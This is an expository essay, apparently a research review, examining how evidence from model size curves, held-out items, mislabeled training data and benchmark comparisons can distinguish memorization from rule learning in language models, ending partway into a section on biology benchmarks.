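Take two tasks with frequencies 0.9 and 0.1, each with three features of weight 1, 0.25 and 0.11. The common task's features have utilities of 0.9, 0.225 and 0.099, and the rare task's have 0.1, 0.025 and 0.011. A network that gets wider one step at a time picks them up in this order:

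| Width | Feature added | Utility | Common task learned | Rare task learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common, first | 0.9 | 74% | 0% |
| 2 | Common, second | 0.225 | 92% | 0% |
| 3 | Rare, first | 0.1 | 92% | 74% |
| 4 | Common, third | 0.099 | 100% | 74% |
| 5 | Rare, second | 0.025 | 100% | 92% |
| 6 | Rare, third | 0.011 | 100% | 100% |

(The percentages are shares of each task's total feature weight, which is 1.36.)

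A network with room for two features learns nothing of the rare task (0%), while one with room for three learns the rare task's first feature and reaches 74%. The rare task has the same weights as the common one, so it is no harder, only less frequent.

If the rare task made up a quarter of the examples instead of a tenth, its first feature would have a utility of 0.25, higher than the common task's second feature at 0.19, and a network of width 2 would learn it. So the size at which models learn a rule depends on both the rule and what else is in the training data.

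Difficulty has a similar effect. In this setting, a complex task is one that spreads its weight over many features. If the rare task's weight of 1.36 were divided equally among its three features, each would have a utility of only 0.045. All three would then rank behind every feature of the common task, and a network would need a width of 4 to learn anything about the rare task. When Huang and colleagues varied complexity as well as frequency, frequency alone no longer predicted the order of learning, but utility still did.

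The trained networks matched the calculation closely. In the simplest version, each task had a single feature, and a network of width N learned only the N most common tasks. When Huang and colleagues extended some runs from 100,000 steps to a million, the networks still didn't learn the tasks they had missed in the shorter run.

The theory assumes that the tasks have nothing in common. Real tasks overlap, and a model that has learned to compare prices can presumably learn to compare dates more easily, so frequency probably matters less in practice than in the theory.

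### How small networks lose what they learn

A small network does learn something each time it sees an example of a rare task. The trouble is that it then unlearns it.

Each training step moves the network's parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss on the current batch. Huang and colleagues prove that the push from the common tasks can't exceed

2√(u_max · δ)

where u_max is the largest utility among the common tasks' features and δ is the total utility of the common-task features that the network hasn't yet captured. In a wide network, δ soon falls close to zero, the common tasks stop pushing, and whatever the network has learned about rare tasks stays where it is. In a narrow network, δ never gets small. The common tasks keep competing for the same few parameters and overwrite the rare task's features between one appearance and the next.

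Their smallest example has one neuron and two tasks. Let θ be the neuron's angle away from the common task and toward the rare one. An update on a rare example increases θ a little, and each update on a common example then shrinks it, so that after G common updates

θ_G ≈ θ₀ · e^(−2ηG)

where η is the step size. If η is 0.001, the neuron keeps 88% of its gain after 64 common updates and 8% after 1,280.

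To test this in the full mixture, they withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then put all of the missed examples into one batch, which left the task's overall frequency unchanged. Longer gaps between these batches hurt learning at every width, and hurt narrow networks far more, so the total number of exposures is not all that matters. The narrow networks learned some of the rare task from each batch but fell back to near zero before the next, while the wide ones kept most of what they had learned and added to it.

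Learning a rare rule can depend on memory because a model has to retain traces of a few examples long enough to combine them with later ones. Huang and colleagues therefore think that memorization can help a model learn a rule. If so, memorization and rule learning are compatible explanations of a rising size curve.

### Invented tasks in real training text

Huang and colleagues then tried the same thing with language models. They trained models of the OLMo design at five sizes, labeled 4 million to 4 billion parameters (the full counts are 7 million to 4.7 billion). All five trained on the same ordinary text, up to 210 billion tokens, so the larger models did not get more exposures.

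They inserted examples of two tasks into this text. No model could have been trained on either task before. They picked 100 words at random and assigned each a hidden number from 0 to 99. Each example consists of three words. In the comparison task, the third word shows whether the first word's number is smaller than the second's, as in "address analyze pony", where "pony" means true. In the addition task, the third word is the one whose number is the sum of the first two, minus 100 if the sum reaches 100. Each task has 10,000 possible word pairs, and the models were trained on half of them and tested on the other half.

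The frequency ranged from about a thousand examples per batch to one example every ten batches. At one example per batch, a full run of 50,000 batches would include each of the 5,000 training pairs about ten times.

Larger models learned both tasks at lower frequencies than smaller models could. They did better on both the training pairs and the held-out pairs. Models could get the held-out pairs right only by working out the order of the hidden numbers or how to add them. On the addition task, only the larger models did this, and only at the higher frequencies. They learned it by grokking, the delayed learning that Song and Ye studied in much smaller models.

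The effect of model size depended on how often comparison examples appeared in training. With 10 to 100 per batch, models of different sizes that had equal loss on ordinary text also had about equal loss on the comparison task, though larger models reached a given loss sooner. With one per batch, the smaller models departed from this pattern one after another, and each stopped improving at a different task loss while the larger models continued to improve.

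The interference showed up here too. Huang and colleagues took the neurons that mattered most for the comparison task and measured how closely their updates from ordinary text aligned with the direction the task needed, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The overlap averaged 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, where it varied widely from batch to batch, and less than 0.0001 in the 1-billion-parameter model.

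One weakness is that models of all five sizes used the same learning rate, and a rate that suits a large model can be too low for a small one. This could explain some of the small models' failures, as it explained a reversed trend in Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' experiments. But it can't easily explain why the small models kept up at high frequencies and fell behind only at low ones.

### A rare rule can look like a rare fact

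For these tasks, version (a) of the inference gives the right conclusion, that accuracy rose with size because larger models learned more structure. But we know this from the held-out pairs, and the size curve alone wouldn't have shown it.

In both the single-feature tasks and the experiment where Nguyen and colleagues had models memorize random bit sequences, models learned the most common items first and learned rarer ones as they grew. Either set of items could produce a straight line like the one for Li's obscure questions, so the line alone can't show whether models were learning rules or memorizing meaningless strings.

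Version (b) has the same problem. If performance on a task depends strongly on model size and small models fail completely, the answers might be stored facts, or they might follow from a rule that the training text seldom uses. Finding that rarer kinds of problem need larger models doesn't help distinguish these explanations, because learned rules show the same pattern, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.

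In version (c), the conclusion that the newer model has learned more structure can be correct even if that model is no better at learning. Its developers may simply have included more examples of a rule that an older model of the same size missed. Huang and colleagues suggest that adding examples of a task may be a cheaper way to teach it than building a larger model.

Items that never appear in the training data, such as the held-out word pairs, are useful for telling rules from facts.

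### The gap between training and held-out accuracy

Two series of models can have the same training curve for different reasons. Suppose both score 40%, 70% and 100% on items from their training data as they get larger. In one series, accuracy on held-out items of the same kind stays at chance, so the gap between training and held-out accuracy grows with model size. The extra parameters in that series store more training items. In the other series, held-out accuracy rises too and the gap stays near zero, because the extra parameters encode a rule that also applies to the held-out items.

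*Too Big to Think* shows that overall accuracy can hide a complete failure on withheld problems. Besides the capital cities, it trained models on single-digit addition and subtraction, using all 200 problems except the four that combine 5 and 7. The smallest model, with 1,460 parameters, answered every training problem correctly and solved each withheld problem in all ten attempts. Three larger models, with 5,260 to 10.6 million parameters, also answered every training problem correctly but failed the withheld ones in all 40 attempts. Overall accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%, while the gap between training and withheld accuracy grew from 0 to 100 percentage points.

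Four held-out problems are too few to support the paper's conclusion that small models are forced to find rules and larger ones tend to memorize. The paper also reports each model's best score from many checks during training. Those checks included the held-out problems, so this favors a model that gets them right only some of the time. The smallest model also hadn't learned to add in general. On problems with numbers up to 19, excluding those with only single-digit numbers, it got 0% of the sums and under 5% of the differences right.

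Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, ran a larger experiment and found the opposite trend over much of its range. They trained two-layer networks to add modulo 113, using half of the 12,769 possible sums, and replaced a set fraction of the training answers with random wrong ones. The networks ranged in width from 17 to 4,097 neurons, or about 6,000 to 1.4 million parameters.

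Mislabeled examples make it possible to distinguish memorization from rule use even within the training data. A network that reproduces a wrong label must have memorized it, because applying the rule would give the correct answer. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) point out in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* that a model in training can't distinguish a wrong label from an arbitrary fact, since the rule predicts neither. Mislabeled sums can therefore stand in for facts in an experiment where everything else follows a rule.

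Liu and Lu report accuracy separately for correctly labeled training items, mislabeled ones and held-out ones. As width increased, the networks went through three stages:

- Narrow networks couldn't fit the false answers and often gave the true ones instead.
- Around the width at which networks could just fit all the training data, held-out accuracy dipped.
- Wider networks reproduced all the false answers, and their held-out accuracy rose again with width.

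Researchers call this pattern double descent because the error on held-out items falls, rises and falls again. It appeared with several training methods and several kinds of arithmetic, though held-out accuracy eventually stopped rising with two of the neuron types Liu and Lu tried.

In the last stage, accuracy on the training items is 100% at every width, so it can't be used to tell the networks apart. The gap shrinks as the networks get wider, which means they learn the rule better while still memorizing all the training items. Between the first two stages, wider networks memorized more but learned the rule less well. Even for one task and one type of network, there is therefore no single answer to whether larger models memorize more or generalize more.

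The position of the dip also depends on weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small. A stronger penalty moved the dip to wider networks. Farné and colleagues find a related trade-off in their mathematical model of learning. A network with enough spare capacity can learn the rule and store the exceptions, but a stronger penalty often makes it learn the rule better and lose some of the exceptions. Two models of the same size can therefore have quite different gaps because their developers chose different settings.

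### When a small gap hides memorization

The gap has the same weakness here as it did with the old and new problems in school mathematics. It closes once a model solves nearly everything by rule, no matter how much the model has memorized.

For example, in *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, with wrong answers for 5% of the sums. By the end, their main model was nearly perfect on both the correctly labeled training sums and held-out sums, so the gap between the two was about zero. It had also memorized practically all of the 2,000 wrong answers, which someone measuring only that gap would have missed.

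Du and colleagues also varied the size of the model. One with 4 layers and a width of 256 memorized every wrong answer, while one with 8 layers and a width of 128 couldn't. They attribute this to width, but the second model also has only about half as many parameters in its layers, so its lower capacity would explain the result equally well.

A second task shows that a rule can need a larger model than memorization does. The models learned facts about invented people, such as who mentors whom, then answered questions that join two facts, like "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" When 10% of the training answers were wrong, a model of the size that had been enough for addition reached only 68% on held-out questions. A model needed 8 layers to do well. The rise in held-out accuracy with size again reflects difficulty, because following two links in a row is harder than adding.

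### When a large gap hides a rule

The opposite error is also possible. In Liu and Lu's networks, low held-out accuracy didn't always mean that the rule was missing.

Networks that learn modular addition represent numbers as waves, much as a clock hand represents hours, and each neuron has one dominant frequency. Liu and Lu removed every other frequency from each neuron. When 80% of the training answers were wrong, the networks did badly on held-out sums before this filtering but could get nearly all of them right afterward. They had learned the rule from the 20% of answers that were correct, but memorizing the wrong ones had masked it.

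They tried a similar filter on a transformer:

| | Correct training items | Mislabeled training items | Held-out items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 100% | 100% | 76.8% |
| After filtering | 98.1% | 36.8% | 87.8% |

The gap on correctly labeled items fell from 23 points to 10 without any further training, so at least half of the original gap came from memorized answers interfering with a rule the model already had.

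Du and colleagues saw something similar in the internal activity of their addition model. Partway through the layers, they could read off the correct first digit for about half of the mislabeled sums, and the memorized digit for only about a tenth. By the last layer, the memorized digit had replaced the correct one almost every time. When they replaced the neuron activity in the later layers with activity from an earlier stage of training, most of the memorized answers disappeared and the model could still add.

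These methods work because the experimenters know what the rule looks like inside the network. Liu and Lu also tried removing the neurons that contributed least to the rule, which doesn't require that knowledge, but this helped much less. For a real exam question, nobody knows which part of the model to keep.

### The gap depends on when training stops

Most of these experiments measure the gap at the end of training, which is a somewhat arbitrary point. In grokking, measuring during the delay would show a large gap that later vanishes.

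In Song and Ye's experiments, this delay appeared only in the larger models. The time a model needed to find the rule fell roughly as N^(−1.11), so doubling the parameters cut it by a little more than half, but memorization sped up even more. If training had stopped during the delay, the result would have looked like that of *Too Big to Think*, with small models that follow a rule and large ones that memorize. With more training, the large models found the rule too. (*Too Big to Think* did train its largest model for 1.5 million steps, fifty times longer than usual, and the gap stayed.)

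Song and Ye could predict fairly well the size at which the delay would begin. Their prediction was the size at which the memorization time and the rule-finding time crossed. Across ten primes, it had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which every run showed a delay, although it was typically about 48% too large. Capacity alone predicted the start of the delay less well.

Capacity is a useful check for the smallest models, because a model that gets every answer right without enough room to store the answers must have found a more compact way to produce them. With the prime 113, the training answers amount to about 43,000 bits. At Song and Ye's estimate of 0.785 bits per parameter, a model would need about 55,000 parameters to store them as a list. The smallest models that solved the task were below that size, but only slightly, and the capacity figure is an estimate, so performance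 on the held-out problems remains the better evidence.

Models don't always learn the rule before they fit the mislabeled examples. Du and colleagues' addition models did. At one point they gave the correct answer to almost all of the mislabeled sums, although they had never seen those answers, and they later switched to the false ones. Liu and Lu's networks began to fit mislabeled items slightly before correct ones. Liu and Lu attribute this to updating on the whole training set at once, which gives each item in a small group of exceptions a stronger push, and they expect the effect to weaken or disappear with small batches.

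*The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) describes generative models that learned a rule by about step 119,000 and began to memorize training examples at about step 492,000. Models with more capacity did both sooner, so the time between the two wasn't necessarily longer. Harder rules took much longer to learn, but memorization began at almost the same step. A model may therefore start memorizing before it has learned a sufficiently hard rule, and its training accuracy will still rise.

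Testing a series of models at several points in training would show whether a gap is closing. But developers rarely publish intermediate checkpoints or say which test items were in the training data.

A held-out set can leak even if none of its items appear in the training data. Addition gives the same result in either order, so if half of all sums are in the training data, about half of the held-out sums appear there in reverse order. A model that memorized its training sums and learned only that order doesn't matter could score around 50% on held-out items. Song and Ye's main experiments avoid this by using division, where order matters, and *Too Big to Think* withheld both 5 + 7 and 7 + 5.

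With those precautions, held-out accuracy is far better evidence than a size curve for training items. We might give a rise in held-out accuracy with model size a probability of 0.9 if the models are learning a rule and 0.05 if they are only storing items, where the 0.05 allows for unnoticed leaks. The likelihood ratio is then 18, which takes even odds to a probability of about 95%. A flat held-out curve is weaker evidence against rule learning, because the rule may be present but masked by stronger effects, or the models may need more training.

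## Knowledge questions and reasoning questions

Held-out items only help researchers who know what the models trained on. An easier approach is to give one series of models a test of knowledge and a test of reasoning, then plot scores on each against model size. If the two curves reliably differed in shape or steepness, researchers could use a new test's curve to tell whether the test measures knowledge or reasoning.

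In 2022, Srivastava and colleagues reported one possible example of such a difference in BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by many researchers. They observed that tasks on which models improve gradually with size tend to involve knowledge or memorization, while tasks on which they improve suddenly often involve several steps.

They described each task's curve with two numbers, whose formulas *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) sets out. Put the models in order of size and take the step in score from each model to the next. Then

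linearity = R / √(mean of the squared steps)

breakthroughness = R / √(median of the squared steps)

R is the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest comes first. Here are two invented series with the same R:

| Scores in order of size | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 10, 12, 11, 13, 50 | 2.2 | 20.0 |

The single large step in the second series raises the mean a lot and hardly affects the median, so breakthroughness is high.

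The pattern did not hold up well when other researchers went through the tasks. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand according to whether scores rose smoothly or stayed near chance and then jumped. They compared the result with the keywords that contributors had given their tasks, and found no clear trend. Jumps were most common for analogies, word senses, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding, and relatively rare for arithmetic and mathematics. A test of knowledge about Hinduism jumped, while object counting and simple arithmetic rose smoothly. (Many of the multi-step tasks were still at chance for every model in 2022, so some may have jumped since.)

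Results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, were nearly the opposite of what BIG-bench would suggest. Gopher and Chinchilla models with 7 billion parameters scored about 25% in all four subject groups, the same as guessing. From those models to the largest ones, scores rose most in the humanities and social sciences and least in science and mathematics.

### How scoring produces a jump

When a test marks only whole answers, accuracy is p^k for a model that gets each of k independent steps right with probability p:

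| Each step right | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 70% | 17% | 3% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

The same steady improvement looks gradual on one-step questions and sudden on ten-step questions. This would explain the BIG-bench observation, but the same effect occurs with any kind of step, including recall. A test that asked for the capitals of ten countries and accepted only complete lists would also produce the pattern in the last column.

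Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made the scoring objection well known. They rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting how many tokens of each answer had to change to make it correct, and reported that the jumps turned into smooth curves, according to Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. Berti and colleagues doubt that this measures arithmetic well. If the right sum is 9724, an answer of 2724 needs only one digit changed but is off by 7,000.

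Multiple-choice questions don't require long answers, but their scoring still involves a threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which a hidden score z = a·log s + b rises smoothly with scale s, and the test records a pass only when z exceeds a threshold τ. The recorded result jumps from 0 to 1 at the scale where z crosses τ.

Scoring doesn't explain every jump. Wei and colleagues confirmed that loss was already improving on six tasks where small models scored at chance. But on three tasks with written answers, the jump remained under every partial-credit score they tried. Du and colleagues (2024), whose work Berti and colleagues review, found that jumps on MMLU remained under two continuous measures of the model's confidence. The jump that Gu and colleagues found in the recall of invented biographies also appears in the loss. This last result fits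 the BIG-bench pattern especially poorly, because the task was pure memorization.

There are other reasons not to read much into the shape. Zhao and colleagues (2026), also in that review, trained many copies of the same small model and found that near the critical size some runs succeeded and others failed. The share of successes rose smoothly, so a series with one run per size can jump or not depending on luck. Sun and Wang (2025) went through leaderboard results for thousands of models and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks, whether of knowledge or of reasoning. (Pooling so many model families could smooth out jumps that happen at different sizes in each.)

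The answer format can even determine whether accuracy rises or falls with model size. In *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026), Qwen3 models attempted spatial puzzles either by writing out a whole path or by choosing one valid move at a time. With whole paths, accuracy peaked at 12.6% at 14 billion parameters and fell to 5.2% at 32 billion, probably because the largest model made more formatting errors. With single moves, which rule out such errors, accuracy rose with each increase in model size, from 2.6% to 10.6%.

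### Fast answers and slow answers

Instead of comparing different tests, Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, tried to separate knowledge from reasoning on the same questions. They had 15 models answer each question immediately ("fast") and again after writing out their reasoning ("slow"). They then defined

knowledge = fast accuracy

reasoning = slow accuracy − fast accuracy

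These are some of their MMLU results:

| Model | Fast | Slow | Reasoning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 53.9% | 50.0% | −3.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 67.8% | 71.8% | 4.0 |
| Qwen 32B | 79.5% | 81.1% | 1.5 |
| QwQ 32B | 77.7% | 85.6% | 7.9 |
| LLaMA 1B | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0.1 |
| LLaMA 8B | 60.3% | 65.7% | 5.4 |
| LLaMA 70B | 81.1% | 82.4% | 1.3 |

Scores on knowledge questions rose by 25.6 points from the smallest Qwen model to the largest, while scores on reasoning questions rose by 5.4. Yang and colleagues conclude that increasing model size improves knowledge more than reasoning, and that reasoning improves little beyond about 8 billion parameters.

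They trace the early gains to models turning fewer right answers into wrong ones when they write out their reasoning. The smallest Qwen model did this to 33% of its right answers, and the 32-billion-parameter model to only 7%. Writing out the reasoning also corrected some wrong answers, but the share of wrong answers corrected stayed between 30% and 37% at every size.

Much of this result follows from the definition. A model that answered every question correctly and immediately would score 100 for knowledge and 0 for reasoning. As fast accuracy rises, slow thinking has less room to improve on it. In mathematics, the Qwen models' reasoning gain rose from 22 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 28 at 7 billion, then fell to 14 at 32 billion. It is far more likely that the largest model could do more of the mathematics without writing anything down than that it reasons less well than the smallest.

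Limited room for improvement explains only part of the smaller gain. The gain also fell as a share of the questions that the fast answers got wrong, from 14% for LLaMA 8B to 7% for LLaMA 70B. But the questions that a 70B model still gets wrong are harder than the ones an 8B model gets wrong, and on MMLU many of them depend on facts that reasoning can't supply.

The two quantities also don't match their names very well. GPT-3 added three-digit numbers without writing out any steps, so its 80% accuracy would count entirely as knowledge, although it was probably applying a procedure. The opposite mistake happens with facts, because reasoning also helps models recall what they have stored. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), reasoning raised one model's accuracy on TriviaQA from 45.2% to 60.1%, and *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found gains even on simple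 questions about a single fact. Yang and colleagues' formula would count these gains as reasoning.

Their finding that fast accuracy rises steeply with size is solid, but calling that accuracy knowledge is an interpretation. I would put more weight on the comparison between the two 32-billion-parameter models. QwQ, which its developers trained to reason at length, gained 7.9 points from slow thinking, while the ordinary Qwen model gained 1.5. Although these two models are the same size, their gains differ by more than those of the smallest and largest Qwen models.

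### Spending compute on parameters or on data

A developer with a fixed computing budget can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) asked whether the best choice is the same for knowledge and for code, which they used as a stand-in for reasoning.

The scaling law shows why it might not be. For a fixed amount of computation, about 6ND, the loss is lowest where

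α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

so a skill that suffers more from a shortage of parameters than from a shortage of text has its optimum at a larger N. (Roberts and colleagues found that this formula fitted individual tests poorly. They fitted a separate curve for each budget and read off its lowest point.)

Researchers trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets and measured their loss on the correct answers in 19 datasets. For a given budget, the best model for knowledge questions was larger than the usual recipe recommends, while the best model for code was smaller and trained on more data. They noticed this pattern in half of the datasets and then confirmed it in the other half.

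Knowledge needed more parameters than code even when the training text had equal shares of factual text and code. Roberts and colleagues tested this at the smallest budget because 58% of their original training text was rich in facts and only 20% contained code, which could have caused the difference. They varied the share of factual text from 22% to 85% and the share of code over a similar range. Increasing the share of text relevant to a skill raised the optimal model size for that skill. They suggest that knowledge needs more parameters because facts are harder to compress.

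This is better evidence than a pair of size curves, because it trades parameters off against data instead of increasing both together. It supports the intuition behind version (b), that storage takes parameters. It's much less useful for diagnosing an unfamiliar test. The optimum for one skill moved by almost 50% depending on the training mixture, so a test could seem to need many parameters because its subject is common in the training text. The comparison of mixtures also covers only the smallest budget, and all the results are for loss.

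### Adding experts without adding width

Mixture-of-experts models offer another way to separate total parameter count from active parameter count, which usually grow together, because adding experts raises the total while hardly changing the number active. Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) compared these models with dense ones, which use all their parameters for every token, in *Mixture of Parrots*.

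Jelassi and colleagues first worked out what to expect from dense and mixture-of-experts models with the same total number of parameters. The number of parameters in a layer grows with the square of its width, so if the dense model has width m, a model with K experts has a width of about m/√K, or m/8 for 64 experts. They prove that a one-layer model below a certain width can't determine whether two points in a network are two links apart, however many experts it has. But a narrow model with many experts memorizes arbitrary labels about as well as a dense one of the same total size.

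Experiments with small models showed the same pattern. In the memory task, models learned phone books of 100,000 to 3 million invented names and numbers. The largest phone book that a model could learn to 90% accuracy depended on its total parameters, even when it used only 2 of its 64 experts at a time. One model with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model ten times that size. In the reasoning task, models had to find the shortest path through networks of 50 points that they hadn't seen before. Extra experts helped little on this task, and accuracy rose with the number of active parameters.

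Jelassi and colleagues then trained larger models on about 65 billion tokens of real text. Performance on trivia and other factual questions followed total parameter count. Mixture-of-experts models did worse than dense models of the same total size on commonsense and mathematics tests. They also had a larger performance gap between mathematics problems from the training data and new ones, as we would expect if they relied more on memory.

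The result on factual questions is consistent with what Li found for rare facts and what *Predictable Confabulations* found for scholarly references, where total parameters also explained recall better. The result on reasoning questions is consistent with the looped models, which got better at nested arithmetic when they did more computation with the same parameters.

Plotting accuracy against both total and active parameters can help distinguish memorization from reasoning when a single size curve can't. If accuracy rises with total parameters and hardly depends on active ones, the model is more likely to be using stored information. If accuracy rises with active parameters, the model probably has to compute something. The test requires models trained on the same text, with total and active parameter counts that vary independently. Jelassi and colleagues had to train these models themselves.

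### Tracing answers to the training text

Wang and colleagues plotted performance against phrase frequency in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, but the plots couldn't separate recall from the use of rules. They then made a more direct measurement, using Pythia models because the models' training corpus, the Pile, is open to search.

Their method starts with phrases of a few words, or n-grams. They pair a phrase from a question with a phrase of similar meaning from its answer, and count how often the two appear in the same document of the Pile. Dividing by the count for the question phrase alone gives an estimate of how strongly the training text links the two:

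P(answer phrase | question phrase) = count of both together / count of the question phrase

They then compute the rank correlation between the corpus probabilities and the probabilities the model assigns to the answer phrases. It is 1 if both sets put the phrase pairs in the same order, and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Wang and colleagues call this correlation distributional memorization and treat a low value as generalization.

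On TriviaQA, the correlation rose with model size and exceeded 0.35 at its strongest. The 57 MMLU subjects were divided into a knowledge half and a reasoning half. The correlation was generally higher in the knowledge half, but it fell with model size in both. Translation and school mathematics showed no significant correlation at any size. The paper concludes that larger models do better on trivia because they memorize more and on the other tests because they generalize more.

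The fall in the knowledge half of MMLU is odd, since those questions supposedly need facts. Wang and colleagues suggest that the facts are rare, and that a larger model has to depart from the frequencies in its training text to recall them. That is plausible, but then the measure isn't tracking how much a model has stored. An invented example with four facts makes this clearer:

| Fact | Strength of the link in the corpus | Small model's probability | Large model's probability |
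|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.97 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.92 |

The small model's probabilities rank the four facts in the same order as their frequencies in the corpus, so the correlation is 1. The large model has learned all four facts, and the small differences among its probabilities are unrelated to frequency, so its correlation is 0. By this measure the large model has stopped memorizing, although it has stored far more about every fact.

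We might therefore expect the correlation to rise as the models in a series learn common facts and to fall once they have learned most of the rare ones too. The TriviaQA results could come from the first phase, but the MMLU results probably don't come from the second, because Pythia models are weak on MMLU. A model that knows very little and gives nearly random probabilities can also produce a low correlation, and this too would count as generalization under the definition.

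Wang and colleagues have some independent support for the trivia result from estimates of how much training on individual documents had lowered the loss on each test question. The estimated influence of documents containing a matching pair of phrases grew slightly with model size for TriviaQA and shrank for MMLU and translation. However, they sampled only 50 documents per question, and these estimates also measure reliance on particular documents rather than how much the model has stored.

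### Flat scores in OPT and Pythia

*Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (Marín, 2025) seems to contradict nearly everything above. Marín tested OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters and Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion. Accuracy on what Marín calls a knowledge task stayed at 19% to 20% throughout, while accuracy on arithmetic rose from 2.4% to 31%. Marín concludes that, in these families, adding parameters beyond 1 or 2 billion barely improves knowledge.

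The knowledge task was 250 mathematics questions from MMLU, including college mathematics and abstract algebra. Yang and colleagues found that mathematics gained more from written-out reasoning than any other MMLU subject, so it's a strange choice for a test of recall. Every model also scored below the 25% that guessing would give. Because of this floor effect, the flat line can't show whether the models' knowledge was growing.

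The scores are too similar to have come from independent guessing. Across the OPT models they ranged from 19.2% to 20.4%, a difference of three questions. Seven models guessing at random on 250 questions would typically differ by about 7 percentage points between best and worst. Most likely, the models shared some bias, such as nearly always picking the same letter, and that letter was correct for about a fifth of the questions.

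Marín interprets the fall in loss from 3.1 to 2.1 as a sign that the models were growing more confident in wrong answers. If this is the loss on the answer letter, the fall could instead come entirely from the models learning that the answer must be A, B, C or D. A model that knew only this, and gave each letter a probability of one quarter, would have a loss of ln 4, or 1.39, which is lower than any loss Marín reports.

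Other results for the same models rule out a general ceiling. Pythia's recall of capital cities and its TriviaQA scores both rose with size. Wei and colleagues had already found that GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models scored at chance on MMLU up to about 10 billion parameters and well above chance at larger sizes. Marín notes that the experiments date from January 2024 and that newer models may behave differently. Newer models do behave differently, and the best now score above 90% on MMLU.

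### Current model families

The largest recent comparison, *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers 16 models and 24 benchmarks. Within each model family, knowledge scores rose more consistently with size than reasoning scores did. In Gemma 3, for example, the largest model was far ahead of the smallest on knowledge but only modestly ahead on reasoning. The researchers warn that training data and other design choices change along with size, so they don't claim that size caused the difference.

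The sizes of the two gains are hard to compare because each scale runs from the worst result in the study to the best. If knowledge scores spanned 25 points and reasoning scores 50, a 10-point gain would be 0.4 on the knowledge scale but 0.2 on the reasoning scale. This scaling can't explain why reasoning scores sometimes fell as models got larger.

Papers differ on which tests they count as knowledge and which as reasoning. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* puts SciQ, a set of science questions, under knowledge, whereas Jelassi and colleagues put it with their commonsense reasoning tests. Differences between the average curves for knowledge and reasoning therefore depend partly on how the tests were classified.

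The steepness of the trend doesn't separate knowledge questions from reasoning questions in current models either. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests knowledge with 899 hard questions across 261 academic fields. On this one test, scores rose by 7.6 points per tenfold increase in size in the Qwen3 family and by 14.8 in Qwen3.5. *Where Larger Models Excel* (2026) averaged reasoning results across mathematics, physics, chemistry and programming. Qwen3-32B beat Qwen3-8B by 6.4 points and GPT-OSS-120B beat GPT-OSS-20B by 7.4, or roughly 11 and 9 points per tenfold increase in size. Both reasoning slopes lie between the two knowledge slopes. The results also show that reasoning scores keep rising past 8 billion parameters when the tests are hard enough.

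One recent result resembles the old BIG-bench pattern. In *STEMVerse* (2026), Qwen3 models improved by about 10 points with each step in size on science questions that require remembering. On questions that require understanding, they hardly improved between 4 and 8 billion parameters, then jumped from 60% to 90% at 14 billion. But this is a single jump in one model family, and some of the question groups may be tiny. On one branch of mathematics, two versions of the 14-billion model scored 66.7% and 33.3%, which would match a group of three questions with two correct answers for one version and one for the other.

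The largest open models still show a link between size and knowledge. *JFinBench* (2026), a test built from recent Japanese financial certification exams, found a correlation of 0.82 between score and total parameters across nine open-weight models. But Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Kimi K3 by 3.5 points with the same 2.8 trillion parameters, after further training of the same base model, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat three models about twice its size. Under version (c), Kimi's gain at fixed size would count as learned structure, but better recall or exam technique could also explain it.

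*VibeThinker-3B* (2026) describes a model with 3 billion parameters that approaches the leading systems on competition mathematics and programming but remains clearly behind large models on knowledge tests. This fits Li's argument that models can learn skills more efficiently but can't compress arbitrary facts. It also suggests that when a very small model departs from the size curve and matches the largest models on a broad test, the test probably doesn't require a large stock of facts.

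That inference also has a gap, though. A small model can't store everything a large one does, but it can easily store the answers to one leaked test. A thousand answers of 20 bits each take up only 20,000 bits, and at 2 bits per parameter a 3-billion-parameter model can store 6 billion bits.

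## Predictions in biology and chemistry

In biology and chemistry, researchers would like models to predict the results of experiments that nobody has run. A model that can only recall published results can't do this, so it matters how a model gets its predictions. De Brouwer and colleagues at the drug company Genentech used version (c) of the inference to help find out.

### Ranking genes in AssayBench

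AssayBench, released in May 2026, tests how well models predict the results of CRISPR screens. In these screens, researchers use gene-editing tools to switch off thousands of genes (or sometimes increase their activity), usually one per cell, and look for cells that change in a particular way. For example, they might look for genes whose loss makes leukemia cells less resistant to a chemotherapy drug. Genes that make a significant difference are called hits.

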